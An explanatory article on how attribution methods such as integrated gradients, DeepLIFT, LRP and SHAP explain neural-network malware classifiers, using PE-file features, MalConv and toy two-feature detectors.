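# Explaining neural-network malware classifiers: how SHAP, LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT fare on program features

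## How neural networks classify programs and why their verdicts resist explanation

Malware is software designed to harm its user, for example by encrypting files for ransom, stealing passwords or giving a stranger control of the machine. A malware classifier takes a program as input and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the program is to be malicious. A score above a threshold counts as a detection. A related task, family classification, groups malicious programs by common origin.

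Antivirus products traditionally look for signatures, rules that an analyst writes by hand to match a small group of malicious files. These rules rarely match new files, which are the norm. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, cite a count across 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to one machine. A trained neural network can still score a file that was absent from its training data, but the score comes with no explanation. An analyst deciding whether to quarantine a program on a hospital server would like to know what in the file drove the score, and so would a developer whose legitimate installer was flagged. Finding out by hand is slow, and Raff and Nicholas estimate that an expert takes around 10 hours to characterise one malicious binary.

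Attribution methods take less work. They give each input feature an attribution score for its share in one prediction. Four of the best known are integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP. Researchers developed and popularised most of them on images, and programs differ greatly from images, starting with how their files are structured.

### The layout of a Windows program, and packing

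Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which consists of headers followed by sections of code and data. The file opens with the DOS header, left over from the operating system that preceded Windows. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) explains that only two of the DOS header's entries still matter: the first two bytes, which spell "MZ", and the value at position 0x3c (60 in decimal), which gives the location of the PE header.

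One part of that header, the COFF (Common Object File Format) header, records the processor type, the number of sections and a timestamp. The optional header, which every standalone program has despite its name, gives the size of the code, the address where execution starts and pointers to tables later in the file. The section table lists each section's name, position and size. By convention, .text holds machine code, .data and .rdata hold data, and .rsrc holds resources such as icons and menus. An import table lists the functions the program uses from system libraries, such as the one in kernel32.dll that opens a file. A request of this kind to the operating system or a library is called an API call.

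Few parts of a Windows program file have a fixed place. Raff, Barker and colleagues point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) that only the DOS header must come first. The PE header can sit anywhere, and a programmer can reorder the sections, or the functions within the code, as long as he corrects the addresses that refer to them. Anderson and Roth note in *EMBER* (2018) that the Windows loader treats section names as arbitrary, although nearly all programs use the customary ones.

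A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a new file with a small routine that restores the original when the file runs. The popular packer UPX, for example, creates a section named UPX1 for the packed data and an empty one named UPX0 that reserves memory for the restored program. Malware authors pack programs to hide their code from analysts. A packed file is not necessarily malicious, though, because ordinary developers also pack programs to make downloads smaller or to keep competitors from reverse-engineering them.

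The evidence indicates that a classifier can still get useful information from a packed program without running it. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes that areas such as the PE header must stay readable because Windows needs them to start the program. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) likewise says that common packers have a limited effect on classifiers because they leave some areas of the file untouched. Raff and Nicholas describe a large study from 2020 in which models could still separate packed malware from packed benign programs, provided that the training data covered the packers and that these were not too novel. The same study found that many packers lower a file's entropy, a measure of how evenly its byte values are spread, although most people had assumed that packing always raises it.

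### Four kinds of input

A malware classifier's features are either static or dynamic. Static features are taken from the file without running it. Dynamic features come from a record of what the program does while it runs, normally inside a virtual machine that contains the damage. Dynamic features have the advantage of recording behaviour, but Raff and Nicholas list several difficulties in collecting them. Malware can detect the virtual machine and hide its malicious behaviour. It may wait for a particular version of some other application, or for a server that has since gone offline. Forcing the program down every path is impractical, since a program with *b* conditional branches has up to 2^*b* paths even without loops. Static features take little computation to extract and are available before the program has done any harm, but they miss whatever packing and similar tricks hide.

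The simplest static input is the file's raw bytes in order. This input needs no parsing, which is useful because malware authors often ignore the file format's rules.

Engineered vectors require more knowledge. The standard example is EMBER, Anderson and Roth's dataset of features from 1.1 million PE files. Five of its eight feature groups need a parser: general file information, header fields, imported functions, exported functions and section properties. The other three, which work on any file, are a count of each byte value, a joint histogram of byte values and local entropy, and statistics about readable strings. Code then turns all eight groups into a vector of 2,351 numbers. Because the vector has a fixed length but the number of possible function names is unlimited, EMBER uses feature hashing, in which a mathematical function maps every name to one of a fixed number of slots (1,024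 for imported functions). *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the scheme to 2,568 numbers and to more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android and PDF. Its additions include 88 features that record the PE parser's errors and warnings, which packed and altered files tend to trigger.

Another kind of input is a list of API calls and permissions. For an Android app, the list might include the permissions it requests, such as access to text messages, and the suspicious functions in its code. A classifier can take the list as a set, with 1 for each item present and 0 for each absent, or take the calls as a sequence, in the order the program made them. Static analysis can recover calls from the import table and the code, while dynamic analysis records them as the program runs.

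Opcodes come closest to the program's logic. An opcode is the part of an instruction that names the operation, such as "move", "compare" or "call". A disassembler translates machine code back into instructions, which yields a sequence of opcodes. A classifier can take the sequence whole or cut it into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive opcodes. The same instructions also form graphs, with blocks of code as nodes and jumps or calls as edges. Static and dynamic analysis can each miss instructions the other finds, because a disassembler may overlook obfuscated instructions and a recording of the program's execution contains only the code that ran.

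The choice of input features determines what an explanation can refer to. Anyone who knows Android can interpret a high attribution score on the permission to send text messages, but a high score on the 40,211th byte of a file is meaningless until somebody works out what that byte is.

Using the most legible input does not necessarily make a classifier less accurate. Anderson and Roth trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on their engineered vectors and compared it with a neural network trained on the raw bytes of the same files. When they allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of benign files, the trees caught just under 93% of the malware and the network caught 92.2%. The comparison covers only these two models from 2018, the trees with default settings and the network after ten days of training.

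### From bytes to a score: MalConv

The neural network in that comparison was MalConv, which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017. Later raw-byte detectors include deeper convolutional networks and transformers (*Bytes to Threats*, 2026), but MalConv is small enough to follow from input to output.

MalConv accepts an input of up to 2 MB (2^21 = 2,097,152 bytes) and cuts off anything beyond that. It pads shorter files with the symbol 256, which cannot be mistaken for content because byte values only range from 0 to 255.

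The network learns an embedding, a vector of eight numbers, for each of the 257 symbols and replaces every byte with the vector for its value. Raff and colleagues did this because the numerical distance between two byte values has no meaning in machine code. If the bytes were fed in as plain numbers, for example, 65 would be treated as close to 66 and far from 232. The embedding treats byte values as unordered categories.

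**Gated convolution.** The network then divides the sequence into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes, which makes about 4,200 windows for a full-length input. It applies 128 filters, or pattern detectors, to each window. If *z_t* stands for the 4,000 embedding values in window *t*, filter *k* computes

*h_k,t* = (*a_k* · *z_t* + *b_k*) × σ(*c_k* · *z_t* + *d_k*),

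where the vectors *a_k* and *c_k* and the constants *b_k* and *d_k* come from training. The function σ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, so the second factor acts as a gate: near 0 it suppresses the filter's response, near 1 it lets the response through.

Max-pooling keeps only each filter's largest response anywhere in the file, *m_k* = max over *t* of *h_k,t*. The position of a pattern therefore doesn't matter, which suits a format whose parts can move around. Max-pooling also prevents the rest of an otherwise ordinary file from diluting the response to a single suspicious passage, such as malicious code injected into a legitimate program.

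**Score.** Fully connected layers turn the 128 maxima into the final score, and the file counts as malware at 0.5 or above.

The final layers receive 128 numbers, each computed from one 500-byte window, so at most 64,000 bytes, around 3% of a full-length input, contribute directly to the verdict. The other bytes matter only in that their windows responded more weakly.

Published counts of MalConv's trainable parameters disagree. Raff and colleagues give 134,632, while Anderson and Roth, who rebuilt the network, give roughly a million. The published layer sizes fit the larger figure, since 128 filters with two weight vectors of 4,000 numbers each already come to 1,024,000. Although MalConv is still tiny by the standards of current networks and all of its arithmetic can be inspected, nobody can tell from that arithmetic why it reached a particular verdict.

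### What a local explanation is

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation in a way that fits all four attribution methods. For an input *x* = (*x*_1, …, *x*_d) and a network's prediction, an explanation is a vector *r* = (*r*_1, …, *r*_d) that scores each feature's relevance to that prediction. The explanation is local, meaning that it applies to one verdict on one program, so a feature that is highly relevant in one file may be irrelevant in another. Warnecke and colleagues define the sign of a score relative to the network's prediction. For a malware detector, it is simpler to fix the direction, so that a positive score always pushes towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign".

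For one class of models such explanations come almost for free. A linear classifier computes

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *w*_1 *x*_1 + … + *w_d* *x_d*,

so the contribution of feature *i* is simply its weight times its value. Drebin, the Android detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built to run on a phone, worked in this way. It gathered permissions, suspicious API calls, network addresses and other static features, applied a linear model, and could show the user the patterns behind a warning. Arp and colleagues report that it caught 94% of the malware with few false alarms. The test collection, which became a standard dataset under the same name, held 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, according to Security Affairs' *DREBIN Android app detects 94 percent of mobile malware*.

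Warnecke and colleagues also studied a network they call Drebin+, which takes the same kind of features as Drebin but passes them through two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Instead of having a single weight, a permission feeds into 200 neurons. Each neuron combines it with every other feature and applies a non-linear function, so the permission's effect on the output depends on what else the app contains.

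When a verdict depends on a combination of features, dividing the credit among them requires a choice of rule. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if an app both reads the address book and sends text messages, and 0 otherwise. For an app that does both, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. If credit is measured by removal, each feature accounts for the entire verdict, and the two shares add up to 2. Giving each feature half looks fairer, but that is also a choice, and attribution methods use different rules. Other architectures add complications. In a convolutional network such as MalConv, an explanation has to trace the result back through pooling. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step, so the relevance of one item depends on the items before it.

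### Why programs are harder to explain than pictures

Those problems affect neural networks in general, including those that classify images, but programs add their own. The most basic is that a byte's meaning depends on its context. At the start of an instruction on an Intel processor, the value 0xE8 (232 in decimal) is the opcode for calling a function. In a header it may be part of a length, since these machines store the lowest byte first and the number 1,000 appears as E8 03 00 00. In an icon it may be a pale shade of grey. MalConv's embedding gives all three the same eight numbers, so the network can distinguish them only by the other bytes in the 500-byte window. Raff and colleagues suspect that this mixture of meanings is also why batch normalisation, a routine aid in training image networks, kept MalConv from learning. With it, their networks never exceeded 60% accuracy in training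 and 50% in testing, which is no better than chance. The failure recurred in four different software frameworks.

The next obstacle is the number of features, which exceeds two million in a full-length MalConv input. Images can be as large, but a person can take in a coloured overlay on a photograph at a glance because neighbouring pixels form a face or a wheel. Warnecke and colleagues make this contrast when they require explanations in security to be sparse, since a practitioner cannot go through a large set of features at once. Engineered vectors reduce the number to a few thousand, but feature hashing can then put several names in the same slot. If one of EMBER's 1,024 import slots gets a high score, an analyst can look up which of the file's functions were hashed to it, and may find two. The model also learned about that slot from every function in the training data that shared it, including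 functions that this file never calls.

Features also change together. If the developer of a harmless text editor packs it with UPX before release, the section names change, most readable strings disappear, the import table shrinks to a few entries, and the sections' byte counts and entropy shift. Packing the file therefore changes hundreds of numbers in its EMBER vector. If the classifier now raises a false alarm, the true reason may well be "this file is packed", but the vector need not contain a feature for that, and an attribution method can only spread the reason over hundreds of entries or concentrate it on a few. This mistake is likely because malicious files in the usual training sets are packed far more often than benign ones, as *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) notes.

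Programs are also harder than images to test by altering the input. One can check whether a region of a photograph matters by covering it with a grey square, and the result is still a photograph, if an odd one. But Windows will not load a program if the "MZ" at the start is altered, and it cannot find the PE header if the value at 0x3c is altered. Changing a single instruction can break the program's behaviour, as Demetrio and colleagues warn. Most of the remaining bytes in the DOS header can take any value, yet a byte's value does not show whether the program depends on it. A method that replaces features will therefore mostly produce off-distribution inputs, artificial files unlike any real program, and the network's training gives no assurance about its output on those.

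The last difficulty is with the labels. "Malicious" is a judgement about what a program does, but a static classifier receives only the file's form. UPX, for example, changes nearly every byte of a program but not its behaviour. The labels are also indirect. Experts cannot spend 10 hours on each of a million files, so dataset makers rely on VirusTotal, which runs some 70 antivirus products on a file. For the first EMBER dataset, Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and as benign if none did, and they concede that this makes the dataset relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues require flags from five products with no known business ties to one another. They also collected 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that, at least 30 days later, enough products flagged for them to count as malicious, although the files had not changed.

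A network trained on such data will use any difference in form that correlates with the label, even if it is unrelated to behaviour. Raff and colleagues found that training on benign files from a clean Windows installation produces models that detect whether a file comes from Microsoft, not whether it is benign. A perfectly accurate explanation of such a model would give the highest scores to traces of Microsoft's authorship, which would not help an analyst understand what the program does.

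## How integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP compute their scores

Attribution methods differ mainly in how they divide credit between features that act together, and a detector with two features is enough to show the differences. In this example, *x*_1 is 1 if a program makes a certain API call and 0 otherwise, *x*_2 is defined the same way for a second call, and an output of 1 means "malicious".

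One detector needs both calls, for instance one that encrypts data and one that deletes files. It computes

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*_1 + *x*_2 − 1).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many networks apply it after each layer. The constant −1 is a bias, which here acts as a threshold. The other detector fires on either call, which would suit two calls that each let a program run code inside another program:

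*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*_1 − *x*_2).

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this second kind to show how gradient-based explanations can fail. Both detectors output 0 for a program that makes neither call and 1 for a program that makes both, and an attribution method has to divide that 1 between the calls.

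The simplest candidate is gradient-times-input, which multiplies each feature's value by the gradient ∂*f*/∂*x_i*, the rate at which the output changes when only feature *i* changes slightly. On a linear model such as Drebin's, this gives weight times value. On the detector that needs both calls, the gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each feature, so each call scores 1 and the total is twice the output. On the either-call detector, the output is flat at (1, 1) because a second call adds nothing once the first is present. Both gradients are therefore 0 and both calls score 0, although nothing else could have caused the verdict. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation.

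### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a way around the flat region. Their method needs a baseline *x*′, a reference input that stands for "no information". It takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

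IG_*i*(*x*) = (*x_i* − *x*′_*i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x_i* dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With (0, 0) as the baseline for the toy detectors, the line passes through the points (α, α). The both-calls detector stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5 and then has a slope of 1 in each feature, so the average slope is 0.5 and each call scores 0.5. The either-call detector has a slope of 1 in each feature until α reaches 0.5 and is flat after that, so each call again scores 0.5.

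Scores computed in this way add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points, and completeness provides a way to check the result. With ten points, the either-call detector gives each call only 0.4, because just four of the points lie on the slope, and the total of 0.8 shows that the spacing is too coarse. A hundred points give 0.49 each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network.

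### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) compares the network's activations at the baseline and the actual input, instead of following the line between them as integrated gradients does. *Not Just a Black Box*, a 2016 preprint, first described the method, and its developers set it out in full a year later. DeepLIFT runs the baseline through the network and records the value of every neuron, called its reference activation. It then runs the actual input and records how much each neuron's activation differs from its reference.

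Credit then travels backwards through the network by means of multipliers. A multiplier is the contribution that a neuron makes to the change in a later neuron, divided by its own change. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a non-linear function *g*, such as ReLU, whose input moves from *z*⁰ to *z*, the rescale rule sets it to

*m* = (*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*⁰)) / (*z* − *z*⁰),

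the change in output over the change in input. If the denominator is close to 0, the ordinary gradient takes its place. Multipliers combine as derivatives do: one multiplies them along each route from a feature to the output and adds up the routes. Multiplying the result by *x_i* − *x*′_*i* gives the feature's score.

In the both-calls detector, the input to the ReLU moves from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each call scores 0.5. In the either-call detector, the ReLU's input moves from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is again 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and each call scores 0.5 even though the gradient at the input is 0.

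Classifiers whose score lies between 0 and 1 usually end in a sigmoid, the function σ in MalConv's gates, which turns an unbounded number, the logit, into the score. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that attributions of this score can mislead. Suppose the logit is *x*_1 + *x*_2 and the baseline is (0, 0), where the sigmoid gives 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost 1, and the first feature gets the whole increase of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, but each feature gets 0.25, although the first now raises the logit twice as much as before. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit instead of the final score. Anyone comparing attribution scores between two malware files needs to know which of the two was explained.

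### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP is the oldest of the four methods. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the network's output as a quantity of "relevance" and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the input. The paper defines LRP by a conservation requirement, that each layer must pass on as much relevance as it receives, and gives several rules that meet it at least approximately.

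The epsilon rule, which gives ε-LRP its name, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each of its inputs contributed. If *a_i* is the value of neuron *i* and *w_ij* its weight into neuron *j* of the next layer, then *z_ij* = *a_i* *w_ij* is its contribution and *z_j* = Σ_*i* *z_ij* + *b_j* is the total, bias included. The relevance of neuron *i* is

*R_i* = Σ_*j* [*z_ij* / (*z_j* + ε · sign(*z_j*))] × *R_j*.

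The small constant ε keeps the fraction from growing without limit when *z_j* is near 0, at the price of absorbing a little relevance.

Biases also absorb or add relevance, which determines the scores in the toy detectors. In the both-calls detector, the ReLU receives 1 from the first call, 1 from the second and −1 from the bias, a total of 1. Each call gets a relevance of 1 and the bias gets −1. In the either-call detector, the ReLU contributes 0 and the final output of 1 comes entirely from the constant bias, so that bias gets all the relevance and the calls get none.

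Bach and colleagues also mention spreading the bias's relevance over the neuron's inputs, which would change both results. With an even spread, each call scores 0.5 in both detectors. They also describe an alpha-beta rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, and users often combine it with the epsilon rule. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule to the final layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional ones. "LRP" in a malware study can therefore refer to different calculations. Warnecke and colleagues tested ε-LRP.

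### SHAP and its variants

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the proceeds. Features join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in output at the moment it joins, and the final score is the average over all possible orders of joining:

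φ_*i* = Σ_{*S* ⊆ *F*∖{*i*}} [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

*F* is the set of all features, *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The output rises from 0 to 1 when the second call joins in the both-calls detector, and when the first call joins in the either-call detector. Each call comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both detectors.

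A network cannot run with features missing, so they need substitute values. In the toy detectors, an absent call is a 0. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average output over inputs that are likely given the known features, an approach called conditional SHAP. To make the calculation feasible, they usually assume that features are independent and draw the missing values without regard to the known ones, an approach called interventional SHAP.

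Lundberg and Lee prove that, once *v* is fixed, Shapley's formula is the only additive method that satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They also asked people on Mechanical Turk to divide credit in two simple games. In one, three men together earn a dollar for each question the best scorer among them answered correctly, and they answered five, four and none. Shapley's rule awards them $3, $2 and $0. Answers from 52 people agreed far better with SHAP than with the version of DeepLIFT available at the time. This is evidence of what people find fair when they know a game's rules, but it has little bearing on whether a score helps them understand an unfamiliar network.

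The exact Shapley formula requires the model's output for every subset of features, which means 2^2351 evaluations for EMBER's 2,351 features. Studies therefore approximate it, and those that report "SHAP" have used at least four different procedures.

KernelSHAP works as a black-box method, one that only queries the network's output. It generates random masks, each of which keeps some features and replaces the rest, runs the network on the results, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the SHAP scores. The idea of a local linear fit comes from an earlier method, LIME, but Lundberg and Lee derive the weights that lead to Shapley values. A mask that keeps *s* of *M* features gets the weight

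π = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*)],

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. Nearly empty and nearly full masks show most clearly what one feature does by itself or on top of all the others. The "SHAP" that Warnecke and colleagues tested is this version, with removed entries set to 0. It takes many queries: for pictures of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples.

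DeepSHAP is a white-box method, meaning it uses the network's weights. It passes DeepLIFT's multipliers backwards, but derives them from exact Shapley values in the parts of the network that are simple enough, such as max-pooling. Shrikumar and colleagues had left open how DeepLIFT should pass credit through a maximum, a step MalConv depends on. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP as the average of DeepLIFT over many baselines, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output at those baselines.

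GradientSHAP similarly builds on integrated gradients. It picks a random baseline from a set of examples and a random point on the line between that baseline and the input, takes the gradient at that point, and averages over many such draws. With a single baseline, it converges to ordinary integrated gradients, which are not Shapley values in general, despite the "SHAP" in GradientSHAP's name.

TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and tree ensembles. It uses the trees' branches to compute Shapley values without going through every subset of features. A study that reports SHAP scores for boosted trees on EMBER's features has most likely used TreeSHAP, and its findings about the method do not apply to neural networks.

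### What an analyst would conclude

| Method | Both calls needed | Either call suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SHAP, absent calls set to 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| ε-LRP | 1 and 1, bias −1 | 0 and 0, bias 1 |

The first three methods correctly show that both calls matter equally, but the scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for both detectors, even though the detectors behave differently. Removing one call silences the first detector and has no effect on the second, so a developer trying to get rid of a false alarm can't tell from the scores whether removing one call will work. He might also wrongly expect it to halve the output of either detector.

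Gradient-times-input and ε-LRP do give the two detectors different scores. In these examples, each call's score equals the effect of removing that call alone, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An analyst who reads the scores in the usual way would still be misled. In the first case, the calls' scores add up to twice the output, and the −1 that makes up the difference belongs to a bias, which a list of features leaves out. In the second case, the analyst would conclude that the calls had nothing to do with the verdict and look for the cause elsewhere. The second mistake is more serious for malware, because a malicious program often has several independent suspicious features, any one of which would be enough for a detector to flag it.

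Such redundancy causes a milder problem for methods that satisfy completeness. If ten interchangeable calls would each trigger the either-call detector and a program makes all of them, each call scores 0.1. A single feature that adds 0.2 elsewhere in the model then ranks first, although the ten calls together contribute five times as much. Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same dilution in DNA, where several copies of one pattern shared its score.

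### How the methods are related

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain much of this pattern. They write each white-box method's score as a slope multiplied by either the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. They show that the methods differ in the slope they use at each non-linear function. Gradient-times-input uses the exact slope at the input, DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the baseline and the input, and ε-LRP uses *g*(*z*)/*z*, the function's output divided by its input.

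For ReLU, both *g*(*z*)/*z* and the ordinary derivative are 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Apart from the small effect of ε, ε-LRP therefore equals gradient-times-input on any network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states this equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues also covers networks with biases, such as both toy detectors.

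Biases do matter for the other relations. In a ReLU network without them, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore equals gradient-times-input, and Ancona and colleagues also showed that DeepLIFT does too. The methods in the table disagree only because the toy detectors have thresholds. A real detector that reacts to combinations of features will normally have them too.

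Ancona and colleagues also found that ε-LRP fails with functions that are not 0 at 0, such as the sigmoid. At *z* = 0.01, a sigmoid *g* outputs about 0.5, so *g*(*z*)/*z* is about 50, and a few features receive most of the relevance. MalConv's gates all use sigmoids, so anyone who applies LRP to it has to choose a special rule for the gates, and that choice will affect the explanation.

DeepLIFT is a one-step approximation to integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation was usually good, especially on simple networks. Warnecke and colleagues left DeepLIFT out of their comparison for this reason, although they list it as applicable to all the architectures they studied. Leaving it out is reasonable for networks like Drebin+ but harder to defend for VulDeePecker, another of their four test systems. VulDeePecker uses a recurrent network to find vulnerabilities in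 source code, and Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation fails on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates.

Their example of the failure is *h*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*_1 − 1) × ReLU(*x*_2). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives the two inputs scores of 0.75 and 0.25. DeepLIFT gives 1 and 1 when it uses the ordinary derivative for the product. Those scores sum to 2, so they break completeness, which DeepLIFT was designed to satisfy. MalConv also multiplies two quantities in this way, so good results for integrated gradients on that network are weak evidence that DeepLIFT works well there.

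SHAP can disagree with both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT when features are not binary. Suppose a detector outputs the smaller of two counts, min(*x*_1, *x*_2), where *x*_1 is the number of files a program encrypts and *x*_2 the number it deletes, and a program encrypts one file and deletes three. The first count is always the smaller along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 3), so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives the second 0. DeepLIFT's rescale rule does the same, while Shapley's formula gives each count 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. In this example, though, an analyst who sees a score of 0 for deletions would miss that the detector's output also depends on them.

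Shrikumar and colleagues consider such zeros misleading and designed a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, to avoid them. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input 0.5 in this example. They tested it on artificial DNA, strings of 200 letters in which they had planted two short patterns called GATA1 and TAL1. For a network that had to recognise strings with both patterns, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes missed TAL1. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers knew where the patterns were, knowledge that analysts rarely have about a malware file.

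DeepLIFT's scores can also depend on how a network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*_1) − 1 − ReLU(*x*_2)) and *g*(*x*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*_1 − 1) − ReLU(*x*_2)).

At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and use it, together with symmetry and a few other conditions, to argue that integrated gradients is the natural choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets. Shapley's formula is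 also the only one to meet its own conditions, yet the two methods disagree about min(*x*_1, *x*_2), so an analyst still has to choose which conditions to accept.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works only on convolutional networks. It takes the maps that the last convolutional layer produces, each of which records where in the input one filter responded, weights each map by how strongly the output depends on it, and adds them up. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the usual reason for choosing the last layer, that it offers the best compromise between meaning and position. The resulting scores are coarse. On MalConv, Grad-CAM could produce no more than one value per 500-byte window, and it cannot be used on Drebin+, which has no convolutional layer. Warnecke and colleagues excluded Grad-CAM from their comparison because they considered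 only methods that work on all common architectures.

### What images supply and programs lack

Of the four methods, LRP was the most closely tied to images when it was introduced. Bach and colleagues described it in terms of pixels throughout and tested it on photographs, handwritten digits and drawings of geometric shapes. *What is relevant in a text document?* extended it to words. DeepLIFT was developed on both DNA and images. Integrated gradients and SHAP have general formulas that don't refer to pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues first demonstrated integrated gradients on two image networks, two language networks and one chemistry network. Lundberg and Lee first demonstrated SHAP on decision trees, the games described above and handwritten digits.

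When Shrikumar and colleagues erased the pixels that each method ranked highest, to turn one digit into another, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input. They infer that saturation is uncommon in that dataset. The digits are therefore an easy test, and a method that does well on them can evidently still fail on the either-call detector.

Images also have a convincing baseline. A black image is a valid input, people see it as the absence of any object, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that image networks score it near zero. For a program represented as a list of permissions and calls, the closest equivalent is a list of zeros, which is intelligible as an app that requests and calls nothing, though such an app would hardly work. In EMBER's format, a vector of zeros would describe a file of no size with an empty header, which Windows could not run. In raw bytes,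 zero is an ordinary value that fills the gaps between sections and occurs inside numbers and instructions. MalConv's padding symbol or an embedding of eight zeros could serve as the baseline instead, and the choice between them can change the scores.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline, even though it matches no word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector should represent an unimportant input. This reasoning is doubtful for byte values, because a value has the same embedding whether it is padding or part of a crucial instruction.

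Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline to the input. This makes sense for images because pixel values vary continuously, so the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph. API calls and bytes are discrete. If a feature is 1 when a program makes an API call and 0 when it doesn't, no program has the midpoint value of 0.5. Similarly, the midpoint between the embeddings of two byte values usually doesn't correspond to any byte. For these features, nearly all points on the line are therefore off-distribution inputs.

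This can alter the scores even when the detector works perfectly. If the both-calls detector is replaced with ReLU(*x*_1 + 2*x*_2 − 2), the output is still 1 for a program that makes both calls and 0 for every other program, so no test on real programs could distinguish the two detectors. Yet integrated gradients and DeepLIFT now give the first call 1/3 and the second 2/3. The difference comes entirely from fractional calls. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. SHAP with absent calls set to 0 still gives 0.5 each, because it evaluates the detector only at whole calls. On larger inputs SHAP has a similar problem, since replacing bytes or header fields at random also produces off-distribution inputs.

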